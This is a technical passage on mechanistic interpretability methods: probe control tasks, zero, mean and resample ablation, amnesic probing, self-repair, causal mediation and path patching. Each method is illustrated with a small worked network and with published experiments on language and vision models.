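The best-known control for this problem comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, by Hewitt and Liang (2019). They trained probes to recover parts of speech from the language model ELMo. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. A probe can learn the random tags only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the accuracy on parts of speech minus the accuracy on random tags.

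| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gains 0.1 points on the real task, but it could have learned almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo.

There are two objections to this control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the random task doesn't resemble language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal probe is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights. The score therefore depends on the representation as well as on the probe's capacity.

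Another control is to probe an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word embeddings. Accuracy alone therefore shows almost no benefit from training, but the random tags were easier to learn from the untrained network, which suggests that the probe relied more on recognising individual words there. If we replaced the weights into the worked network's hidden layer with random ones, a probe would almost certainly still read the value of a perfectly, because four random mixtures of a and b are more than enough to solve for both.

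Researchers can also try to predict the variable from the raw inputs, or from simple measurements of them. If these predictions are as accurate as the probe's, the network may only be passing the information along. In the worked network, a is an input, so no probe on a hidden layer could predict it better than the inputs do.

The right control depends on which shortcut is available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to separate successful from failed hidden states. A probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position and using that position's success rate, so one of the paper's controls shuffled the labels within each position. All 50 probes at the layers studied beat this control, with AUROCs higher by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a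 probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the property. That may be right, but a network can encode a property without using it. Probes on h1 and h2 in the worked network will get matching results on all of these controls.

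### Readable without being needed

We can keep the input fixed and change only the model's task. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, gave Qwen3.6-27B passages in 20 languages and a table that paired languages with symbols. One instruction asked for the passage's language, another asked for the symbol paired with that language, and a control instruction asked whether the passage contained a question mark. A single linear probe, shared by all the instructions, identified the language in 80.8% of cases when the model had to name it and in 57.5% under the control instruction, compared with 9% with shuffled labels. The probe could therefore read the language even when the task didn't require it, though less accurately.

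In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested a readable variable by intervening on it. They used an effect from behavioural economics in which people take more risk after a loss that is still open than after one they have settled. From 756 pairs of prompts, they computed a direction at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, the difference between the model's average activations for settled and open outcomes. On other sets of prompts, this direction ranked the two members of a pair correctly 75% to 93% of the time, although the lowest figure comes from only 12 pairs.

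They then added the direction to the model's activations while it chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 francs and a risk level between 1 and 5. The median change was zero at every strength they tried. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs, whether they pushed towards "settled" or "open". Within matched pairs, the strength of the signal was also almost uncorrelated with the choice (0.072 for the wager and 0.001 for the risk level).

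This is good evidence that the direction doesn't control bets at that place in that model, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the variable at all. Walsh and Barkett edited only one layer, and only at the last token. When they asked the model directly to classify an outcome as settled or open, the push raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%, and accuracy stayed near chance. If an edit barely affects a judgement about the variable itself, its failure to affect bets doesn't tell us much about whether bets depend on the variable.

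### When a variable becomes readable

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked at the same gap during training, using six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, eight points in training, and four families of tasks. At each point, Xun trained a probe, added its direction to the activations, and compared the change in the model's answer scores with the change from adding random directions of the same length.

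The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model from the earliest checkpoint, at 1,000 training steps. The models' own answers improved much more slowly. The largest model's AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.909 by the end of training. Pushing along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. Of the five exceptions, four were negative effects, all within the first 2,000 steps, and one was positive. Chance alone would produce about two exceptions.

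Xun describes this as representations becoming readable before they become causal. The first half is well supported, though without an untrained network for comparison we can't tell whether training made the variable readable or it could already be read from the prompts. The second half is doubtful, because no model showed a significant effect at the final checkpoint. By then, though, the largest model usually scored right answers above wrong ones, so it must have been using information about the answer in some form that the experiment didn't find a way to change.

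The choice of direction may be part of the reason. Xun added the probe's weights to the activations. Those weights read a variable out, but the variable can change along a different direction, as the rescaled version of the worked network showed. A probe with weights (0, 1, 0, 0) reads the variable a perfectly from h2. Adding those weights to the hidden state changes only h2, which does not affect y, even though the network uses a. Walsh and Barkett avoided this problem by using the difference between average activations. In the worked network, that difference is (2, 2, 0, 0), and adding it changes y.

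### Underused rather than unused

A variable can also influence the output less than it should. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, studied four models that take speech as input. The task was to recognise a speaker's emotion, or to tell a question from a statement, when the words were the same and only the tone of voice differed. They gave each model the audio, a bare transcript, or a transcript with the tone described in words, and calculated

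recovery = (audio − transcript) / (described − transcript),

where each term is the share of clips of the relevant kind that the model recognised. A recovery of 100% means that hearing the tone helped as much as reading a description of it.

To test whether the tone was readable inside the model, the researchers applied the model's output matrix to hidden states in earlier layers. They also compared probes on the audio encoders with probes on untrained encoders, and used shuffled labels as a further check. In 7 of 11 combinations of model and task, the tone was readable in late layers but the model's answers fell well short of full recovery. For questions and statements, three models recovered 30% to 36%. The fourth, DeSTA2.5-Audio, recovered nothing. It answered "statement" to every clip unless the description was in the text, even though its hidden states separated questions from statements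 perfectly.

The title overstates the result a little. The later layers can respond to the signal, so "underused" is more accurate than "ignored". Adding the difference between the two classes' average activations moved the answer scores in the expected direction in all 18 combinations tested. In one model, this raised the share of angry clips recognised from 37% to 100%, although adding the difference at high strength also made some correct answers for other clips wrong.

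In a second study of emotion recognition, *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, the same two researchers located the loss more precisely (Peng and Nuchged, 2026). The models' answers were right 47.4% of the time on average, while a probe on the hidden state at the same position reached 75.2%. Part of the gap arose in the final choice between the four options, where correcting each model's fixed preference for some options raised its accuracy by 1 to 14 percentage points. The rest came from information in the hidden state that the scores for the four options didn't reflect.

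They tested whether the models used this remaining information by swapping four of the directions that carried it between recordings of the same speaker saying the same sentence with different emotions. This changed at most 2.1% more of the answers than swapping random directions did, while swapping the directions that the answer words read directly changed 1.8% to 36.3% more. The probe had picked up more than loudness or pitch, since the emotion remained readable above chance after they removed everything they could predict from 20 acoustic measurements. But the result depends on the layer. In one model, the same kind of swap had its largest effect in a middle layer, where it matched the effect of swapping the directions that the answer words read.

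Even a change in what we can read from a network is a poor measure of what the network uses. Mazaheri patched three components at one layer. They shifted the readable language by amounts within 12% of one another, but their effects on the model's answer differed by a factor of 7.4.

### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Removing part of a network directly tests whether the network uses it, but there is no neutral value that means "removed". Researchers mostly choose among three replacements. Zero ablation sets the part to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set, and resample ablation sets it to the value it takes on an unrelated input.

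If the four inputs of the worked network are equally common, the average of h1 is zero, so the first two are the same. Suppose instead that a is +1 on 90% of inputs. The average of h1 is then 0.8, and the three methods give different errors in y:

| Replacement for h1 | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Zero | 4.00 |
| Mean (0.8) | 1.44 |
| Value from a random input | 2.88 |

Zero ablation does the most damage because it also removes the constant 0.8, which carries no information about the input. Resampling does twice the damage of mean ablation because the wrong value it substitutes also varies. Because of such differences, the methods can give different results about which parts of a network matter most.

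Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. Take two prompts that differ in the variable of interest, let m be the midpoint between a unit's values on them, and let Δ be its value on the second prompt minus its value on the first. Replacing the unit's value on the first prompt with v is then a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A λ of 1 leaves the signal intact, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. In the example above, mean ablation sets h1 to 0.8. On most inputs a is +1, so λ is 0.8 and most of the signal survives. On the rare inputs where a is −1, λ is −0.8, so the ablation nearly reverses the signal.

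### Erasing everything that predicts a variable

Instead of removing a unit, we can remove a variable. If a linear probe reads it with weights w, the projection

h → h − w(wᵀh)/(wᵀw)

deletes the part of the activation that this probe uses. A new probe may still be able to read the variable from what is left. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the two steps, training a probe and projecting out its directions, until a new linear probe did no better than guessing the most common label. They then let BERT continue from the cleaned activations and measured how well it predicted words. They called this comparison of lost information with lost behaviour amnesic probing.

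Deleting directions does damage whatever they contain, so they also deleted the same number of random directions. These are the results for the last hidden layer, where BERT predicts about 94% of words correctly when the words are visible in its input:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction afterwards | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
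| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes could read where phrases start and end, but deleting this information didn't hurt word prediction. Deleting parts of speech hurt it a great deal. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much deletion hurt prediction, although six is a small sample for a correlation. The first row shows why the random control is necessary. Erasing grammatical relations severely hurts prediction, but it removes 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random does nearly as much harm.

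Erasing one variable can also erase others correlated with it. Suppose a and b are equal on 90% of inputs and we want to erase b from the worked network. The first projection deletes h3. A new probe can then predict b with 90% accuracy from the copies of a, so the procedure deletes those too, and y falls to zero on every input. We would wrongly attribute the whole drop to b. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving BERT the erased property back as an extra input and retraining its final layer. For detailed parts of speech, accuracy rose from 12.3% to 92.7%. For grammatical relations it only reached 73.8%, so the erasure had also removed other information. The retrained layer might have learned to use the property in a new way, so even a full recovery doesn't prove that the erasure removed only that property.

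None of this tells us where in the activations the network read the variable. If we erase a from the worked network, the probe with weights (½, ½, 0, 0) finds both copies, and one projection turns (a, a, b, 0) into (0, 0, b, 0). Compare this with removing the copies one at a time:

| Set to zero | Accuracy of a new probe for a | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 100% | b |
| h2 | 100% | 2a + b |
| h1 and h2 | 50% | b |

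Erasure has to continue until no probe can recover a, so it always deletes the unread copy along with the other. The output would still lose 2a if the output weights were (0, 2, 1, 4) or (1, 1, 1, 4). The three networks have the same hidden states, probe and cleaned activations, but they read a from different places.

### Backups and counterweights

Removing one copy at a time looks like the obvious remedy, but it fails if other parts make up for the loss. Add a unit to the worked network that contributes

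k = 2h2(1 − h1²)

to the output. On normal inputs h1² is 1, so k is zero and y is still 2a + b, with a coming through h1 as before. If we set h1 to zero, k becomes 2a and the output doesn't change. Setting h2 to zero has no effect either. Only setting both to zero removes a. Patching would have revealed the role of h1, because giving it the opposite value leaves h1² at 1 and the backup off.

GPT-2 small shows something similar when it completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help write "Mary" to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate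 effects.

A researcher can't tell a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant part by its activation, its gradient or the effect of removing it alone. In the worked network, h2 is the same on all three measures with or without the extra unit. Gong and colleagues therefore remove the main heads first, then score every other head by how much more its removal matters afterwards. This ranking picked out the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at a similar depth, the score fell to 0.40, which shows that the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general. To use the method, a researcher must already know which heads to remove first.

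Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this kind of compensation on ordinary text. They defined the direct effect of a head as the amount that its output adds to the score of the correct next token without passing through later layers, and

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair has been found in many late heads across several families of models. It was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's direct effect.

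Some self-repair happens without backup components. The final normalization divides the residual stream by its length, so removing one part makes the others count for more. If the stream is (3, 4), its length is 5 and normalization turns the second entry into 0.8. Without the first entry, the length is 4 and the second becomes 1. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for 30% of self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of it, in one setting, to heads that lower the score of a token that earlier layers already predict. When an ablation removes the earlier prediction, these heads stop lowering the score.

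Ahmad and colleagues argue that most self-repair works like this second mechanism. Suppose the output weight of h1 were 3 and a later unit subtracted h1 from the output, so that the total was still 2a + b. Removing h1 would eliminate its direct contribution of 3a but also stop the subtraction of a, so the output would fall by only 2a. By Rushing and Nanda's formula, the network would have repaired a third of the damage, even though the later unit followed the same rule before and after the removal.

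To test this, they had four language models judge statements as true or false, changed the strength of the one or two neurons that mattered most, and measured how the contributions of 81 later directions responded. For 68 of them, the contribution changed linearly with the neurons' strength, as it should if the directions respond in proportion rather than switching on at some threshold. Fifty-two of the 68 were counterweights, which opposed the main neurons in the intact model. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at other strengths fairly well. They studied only one task in these four models and chose the 81 directions because those directions write words for truth or falsity, so we can't say how common counterweights are in general. But where counterweights exist, a small effect of ablation can accurately measure a part's net contribution while underestimating its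 direct contribution.

### General damage

Removal can also make an irrelevant part look necessary. Suppose we try to erase the copy of a in h2, using a probe that takes only h2 and h4 as input. Since h4 is always zero, its weight doesn't affect the probe's predictions on the data, and training could give h2 and h4 equal weights. Projecting out that direction turns (a, a, b, 0) into (a, a/2, b, −a/2), and the output becomes 2a + b − 2a = b. We removed only part of a copy that the network doesn't use, but the output no longer depends on a, because the edit also made h4 nonzero and activated the dormant pathway through it.

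*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) compares ablating a block with making an edit of the same size that is unrelated to what the block computed. Mean ablation of a block adds a list of numbers to the residual stream. Kousar and Zia added the same numbers in shuffled order and compared the damage on 50,000 images. In DeiT-Small, a transformer that classifies images, the real ablation reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the shuffled version did. In MambaVision-T, which combines attention with another kind of layer, the average difference across blocks was at most a few hundredths of a point. Most of the damage from removing one MambaVision-T block therefore came from disturbing the network at that point. However, removing a block reduced accuracy by only 0.34 points on average, so there was little damage to explain.

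Removing all of MambaVision's blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. It also did far more damage than the shuffled edits did together. The blocks do contribute something specific, but the others compensate when only one is removed. Redundancy and general damage can both affect the same experiment.

A control of matching size can also be too strict. In the worked network, setting h1 to zero changes y by 2. An edit of the same size to a random unit changes y by 2, 0, 1 or 4, for an average of 1.75. The average is this high because some of the random edits land on h4. Compared with this average, the content of h1 hardly matters, although h1 is the only unit through which a reaches the output.

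### Selective loss

If removing a part hurts only the tasks that need a variable, that also suggests the damage is probably not general. Mazaheri tested this with the passages and instructions described above, replacing the residual stream at layer 39 with its average over the other examples with the same instruction. Accuracy fell from 98% to 38% at naming the language and by 12 percentage points at giving the matching symbol, but rose by 8 points on the question-mark task. This is also a kind of selectivity, but it compares losses of task accuracy, whereas Hewitt and Liang's measure compares probe accuracies.

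The control task has to be one that the model can fail. Setting the output of the layer's MLP to zero lowered the control task's score by 22 points and left the two language tasks unchanged, so it met this requirement.

Averaging the residual stream removes everything that distinguishes one passage from another, so this result doesn't show that the language signal was responsible. Mazaheri therefore also tried a much smaller removal. Patching in activations from a passage in another language often made the model give the symbol for that language. Deleting a single direction for the new language from the patched state reduced how often this happened by 11 to 19 points. Deleting a random direction, scaled to remove the same amount of activation, changed the rate by at most about 1 point. The direction carries part of the effect, but at least half remained after its removal.

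Selectivity cannot show which of two copies of a variable a network uses. If the worked network has one task that needs a and another that needs b, erasing both copies of a makes the first task fail and leaves the second unaffected, whichever copy the output depended on. To tell the copies apart, we have to change a in the input and let the change reach the output through one copy at a time.

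## Path mediation as a test of which route carries information

In the example network, changing a from −1 to +1 raises the output by 4 if only h1 responds, but has no effect if only h2 does. Path mediation applies the same procedure to networks whose routes are too complex to work out from the weights. It measures how much of an effect travels along one route while the others are held fixed.

### Direct and indirect effects

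The definitions come from research on cause and effect in people. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients who get headaches take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and through aspirin, the mediator.

Let m(x) be the value of the mediator on input x, and let y(x, m) be the outcome when the input is x and the mediator is m. For a change from the base x to the source x′,

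total effect = y(x′, m(x′)) − y(x, m(x)),

direct effect = y(x′, m(x)) − y(x, m(x)),

indirect effect = y(x, m(x′)) − y(x, m(x)).

For the direct effect, the patient takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. For the indirect effect, the patient doesn't take the drug but takes the aspirin that the drug would have led them to take.

These are called natural effects because the mediator takes a value it would really have had. The older controlled direct effect fixes the mediator at a value the researcher chooses, so it can differ from the natural direct effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the patient takes no aspirin without treatment. The controlled direct effect is not zero if the researcher fixes the aspirin at a normal dose.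 The indirect effect has no controlled version because the direct route contains no variable that one could hold constant to block it.

In medicine, natural effects are hard to measure because nobody can both take and not take a drug. A network can run on both inputs, so we can compute every term. The indirect effect through a part of the network is the effect of patching that part. Geiger and colleagues call a hidden vector a complete mediator if its indirect effect equals the total effect. In the worked network, h1 completely mediates a change in a, and h2 mediates none of it.

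The effects along two routes can also have opposite signs. Pearl gives the example of a contraceptive pill that may cause thrombosis directly but also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of thrombosis. The total effect could be close to zero even though both routes matter.

### When two routes interact

In a linear network, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. In a nonlinear one, they may not. Suppose that h goes from 0 to 1, that m copies h, and that

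y = h + m + hm.

| h | m | y | Routes that carry the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | direct |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | through m |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | both |

The total effect is 3, the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is 1. The remaining 1 comes from the product hm, which needs both changes, so it belongs to neither route alone.

Pearl proved that, even with such interactions, the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. To find the reverse direct effect here, we start with h and m both at 1 and return h to 0 while m stays at 1. The output falls from 3 to 1, so the reverse direct effect is −2 and the total effect is 1 − (−2) = 3. The direct route therefore contributes 1 if we start from the base and 2 if we start from the source.

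Some researchers assign the interaction to one of the routes by convention. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) combines a "pure" effect along one set of routes with a "total" effect along the rest, so that they add up to the overall effect. In this example, we could report 1 for the direct route and 2 for the route through m, or the reverse. Both splits are correct, and we can't use an experiment to decide between them.

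The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. Here 1 + y = (1 + h)(1 + m). If we measure log₂(1 + y) instead of y, the total effect is 2, each route contributes 1, and the interaction is zero.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied these definitions to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. In one example, the prompt is "The nurse said that", and the outcome is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". The model assigns 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" instead of "nurse", the ratio is about 13.1. Vig and colleagues measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it has with "man".

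They used other sentences to study attention heads. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as patching all of them. The heads' separate effects added up to within about 11% of their joint effect in every size of GPT-2 tested. The direct and indirect effects also roughly added up to the total, which requires a change in the mediator to have about the same effect whichever input the model receives. This is surprising in such a nonlinear model.

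For neurons, by contrast, the separate indirect effects in GPT-2 small added up to 4.0, but patching all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons reinforce one another, but some of the gap may come from measuring effects with a ratio of two probabilities. This ratio is the exponential of a difference in logits, so contributions that add in the logits multiply in the ratio. If ten neurons each raised the ratio by half, their separate effects would add up to 5, but their joint effect would be 1.5¹⁰ − 1, or about 57.

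### Path patching, step by step

An indirect effect includes everything that results from changing a component. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) points out that patching an attention head doesn't reveal whether the head affected the output directly or through a later component.

In the version of the worked network with a counterweight, the output weight of h1 is 3 and a later unit u = −h1 adds its value to the output. The output is still 2a + b. Patching h1 from −1 to +1 raises the output by 4, the sum of +6 along the direct connection and −2 through u.

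To measure the route through u, we can't hold h1 constant, because h1 has to change for u while staying the same for the output. Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect handles this by giving each function the new values along the chosen connections and the base values along all others. With h3 fixed at +1,

effect through u = y(h1 = −1, u = −1) − y(h1 = −1, u = +1) = −3 − (−1) = −2.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, turned this idea into a procedure for transformers and named it path patching. It works as follows:

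1. Run the model on the base input and on the source input, and record the activations from both runs.
2. Choose a sender, such as an attention head, and a receiver, such as the input to a later head or the final residual stream.
3. Run the base input again with the sender at its source value. Freeze all other attention heads at their base values, so that the change can't travel through them. Record what the receiver now gets.
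4. Run the base input a final time with the sender back at its base value, but give the receiver the recorded input.
5. Recompute everything after the receiver, and compare the output with that of the ordinary base run.

They applied this to GPT-2 small and the kind of sentence described earlier, in which John is named twice and the right completion is "Mary". The source was the same sentence with three unrelated names. They began at the output and looked for heads with a large direct effect on the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". These were the three heads that help write "Mary" and two that work against it. They then used the queries of the three helpful heads as the receiver, and found four earlier heads that steer their attention away from the repeated name. By working backwards like this and using some other tests, they assembled a circuit of 26 heads.

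### The choice of what to freeze

The result of path patching depends on which components are frozen. Wang and colleagues froze attention heads but recomputed MLPs and normalization layers, so their "direct" effect of a head on the output includes any route through later MLPs. In the counterweight network, the direct effect of h1 would be 6 if u belonged to a frozen attention head, but 4 if u were an MLP neuron, which the procedure would recompute. Geiger and colleagues note that simpler versions freeze nothing, so the sender also affects the receiver through every component between them.

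The measured effect of a path also depends on the values of the frozen parts. In the example with y = h + m + hm, freezing m at its base value gives a direct effect of 1, while freezing it at its source value gives 2. A report of a path effect is therefore incomplete unless it lists the frozen parts and the run that supplied their values.

An attention head's keys affect where it attends, and its values determine what it collects there, because the head takes a weighted average of the values. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that take images and text, patches keys and values separately. In the model it examines, four heads share each set of keys, so replacing the stored keys would affect all four. The study instead uses the source's keys to recalculate one head's attention scores for the image positions, without patching the other heads.

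Blocking a connection is a cruder test than path mediation because it doesn't hold the other routes fixed. If a head gives three positions weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and we block the first, the softmax raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. The damage then reflects both the missing information and the extra weight on the remaining positions.

### Testing a set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any number of paths. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to a running total. Written out in full, its output is

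f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x appears four times, once for each path from input to output. If we treat the four appearances as separate inputs, we can change the input to one path without changing the others. For example, to test whether f₁ uses the output of f₀, we change only the x in f₀(x) inside f₁(f₀(x) + x).

A hypothesis in this framework is a list of important paths. The researcher feeds the source input into every path that isn't on the list. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same. The score is

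proportion explained = 1 − (average change with the unlisted paths replaced) / (average change with all paths replaced).

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method to check an existing explanation of induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan". In the simplest account, a head in an early layer records at each token which token came before it. An induction head then attends to a token whose predecessor matches the current token, and copies the token it attends to.

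The test used a small two-layer model with two induction heads, and its baseline replaced all the paths through these heads. The simple account described a real mechanism but explained only 28.2% of the heads' effect on the model's loss. Adding routes through first-layer heads that attend to their own position, along with other small changes, raised this to 48.6%. Allowing matches on several recent tokens raised it to 55.2%. One of the two heads also seemed to favour words that tend to repeat, whatever came before them, and adding the routes for this raised the total to 73.5%.

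A high score means the listed paths are enough to explain the changes in output, but the list may be incomplete. If five identical components determine the output by majority vote, any three of them explain it perfectly, so different lists can pass the same test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also warn that the test counts a path as unimportant if it carries no information on the tested text or if other paths cancel its effect, and either condition could change on other text.

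### A route that carries less than a probe can read

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, used a task for which one can write down the likely intermediate steps in advance. The model receives a number N from 0 to 999, a number base B from 2 to 30, and a digit position D. It has to give the digit at that position when N is written in base B:

answer = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B.

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, Bᴰ is 16 and N/Bᴰ is about 15.94, which rounds down to 15. Dividing 15 by 16 leaves a remainder of 15, so the answer is 15. The model writes every answer with two decimal digits.

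Three 10-layer transformers trained from scratch correctly answered an average of 99.83% of questions with combinations of N and B that were not in training. In the test prompts, N comes first, then B, then D, then a marker after which the model writes the answer. Attention can therefore carry information about N and B to the position that holds D.

Linear probes could read the intermediate steps at that position. They recovered Bᴰ with an R² (the share of variance predicted) of 1.00 at layer 0, the first layer, and N/Bᴰ, both before and after rounding down, with an R² of 0.96 at layer 2. The final answer was most readable late in the network at the output positions, with an R² of 0.94. A linear model that received only N, B and D scored no higher than 0.50 on any of these quantities. Probes on untrained networks did much better than this linear model and sometimes nearly matched probes on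 the trained ones, so training may not be what made the steps readable. Still, the results suggest that the model works through the formula at D and passes the result on.

To test this, Darade and Thorat first blocked attention from the output positions to the position of D, in more and more layers:

| Blocked layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 99.83% |
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| 0–2 | 55.85% |
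| 4–9 | 99.75% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |
| 0–9 | 32.06% |

The largest drops come when the blocked set grows to include layer 1, which reads what layer 0 wrote at D. The later layers partly make up for the loss. Blocking layers 0–1 causes a drop of about 27 percentage points and blocking layers 2–9 causes a drop of about 9, but blocking both sets causes a drop of 68.

Darade and Thorat argue that this early dependence doesn't fit a model that mainly reads N/Bᴰ from D, because that quantity is most readable at layer 2. But probes could already read it well before layer 2, so the timing is only weak evidence. Blocking also can't show what the outputs were reading.

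They therefore replaced what travels along the route, using runs of the model on an original prompt and a donor prompt. In the original run, they gave the output positions the donor run's keys and values at D. The position of D kept its original state, so the change could reach the answer only through what the output positions read there. When they did this in layer 1 alone, with donors that differed only in D, the model gave the donor's answer in 67.63% of cases and kept the original answer in 25.11%.

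The main test replaced the keys and values in every layer with those from donor prompts that differed from the original prompt in only one of the three inputs, N, B or D. If the outputs read N/Bᴰ at D, a donor with a different N should change the answer. The table's examples use an original prompt with N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, whose answer is 15.

| Donor differs in | Example of a donor (N, B, D) | Donor's answer | Model keeps original answer | Model gives donor's answer |
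|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 100, 16, 1 | 06 | 100% | 0% |
| B | 255, 10, 1 | 05 | 100% | 0% |
| D | 255, 16, 2 | 00 | 0% | 99.84% |

Only a change in D transferred. The network uses this route to determine which digit to output, but the quantities involving N and B that a probe can read at D have no visible effect along it. This resembles the h2 example, but in a trained network and with a richer variable. Darade and Thorat suggest that this may happen because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. Operations that help at the output positions may therefore produce similar quantities at D, where they aren't needed.

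The zeros are counts of whole answers, so a change in N or B along this route could have shifted the scores slightly without changing the highest-scoring digit, and the test would not have detected it.

Darade and Thorat tested one route in detail but did not work out how the output positions combine what they receive, so the model might still carry out something like the formula there. They also searched backwards from the outputs for a small set of attention connections that was enough for the task. The resulting circuits kept about 20% of the connections, counted layer by layer, and answered 93.40% of questions correctly. N, B and D reached the outputs mostly by separate routes, and 17 of the 18 links between positions appeared in all three networks. This supports the idea that the inputs come together late. But the search shows only that these connections are sufficient, and Darade and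 Thorat state that it does not prove the circuit is unique or minimal.

### A number held back for the next digit

A route can also look unused because its effect comes later than the measurement. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found an example in Gemma4-12B-it, an open model that accepts text and images. They gave it addition and subtraction problems with two-digit answers, which it writes one digit at a time.

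They first trained a 22-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, at layer 43 of 48 and the last position of the prompt, so that swapping its contents between two calculations swapped the answers. They then split it into two parts. The 9 readout directions line up with those the output layer uses to tell the ten digits apart. The other 13 directions, the hidden ones, are at right angles to every difference between the digits' output vectors, so the output layer can't use them to tell the digits apart.

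Swapping only the hidden part produced the donor's complete answer in 3.2% to 6.4% of cases, depending on the type of question. When the donor's first digit differed from the original's, swapping the readout part gave the donor's first digit an average probability of 94.7%, compared with 14.0% when swapping the hidden part. Taken alone, these results suggest that the model hardly uses the hidden part, even though that part contains enough information to identify the number.

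Juan and colleagues then took the two parts from different donors. For example, while the model calculated 17 + 14, they gave it the readout part from a calculation whose answer is 52 and the hidden part from a second donor, whose answer is 57. Both answers start with 5, so the readout part holds that digit in place while the hidden part changes. Over many such triples, the probability of the shared first digit was 0.965, almost the same as when both parts came from the same donor. But the model then wrote the hidden part's number in 69.2% of cases and the readout part's in only 3.7%. With a hidden part from an unrelated number, it wrote the second donor's number in 8.9% of cases.

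The model's structure allows the edited position to affect the next step by two routes: the digit the model has just written, and the keys and values it has stored for that position. In a separate experiment, Juan and colleagues supplied the same first digit in every run, which left only the stored keys and values as a route. The second digit from the hidden part was then the model's top choice in 77.6% of cases.

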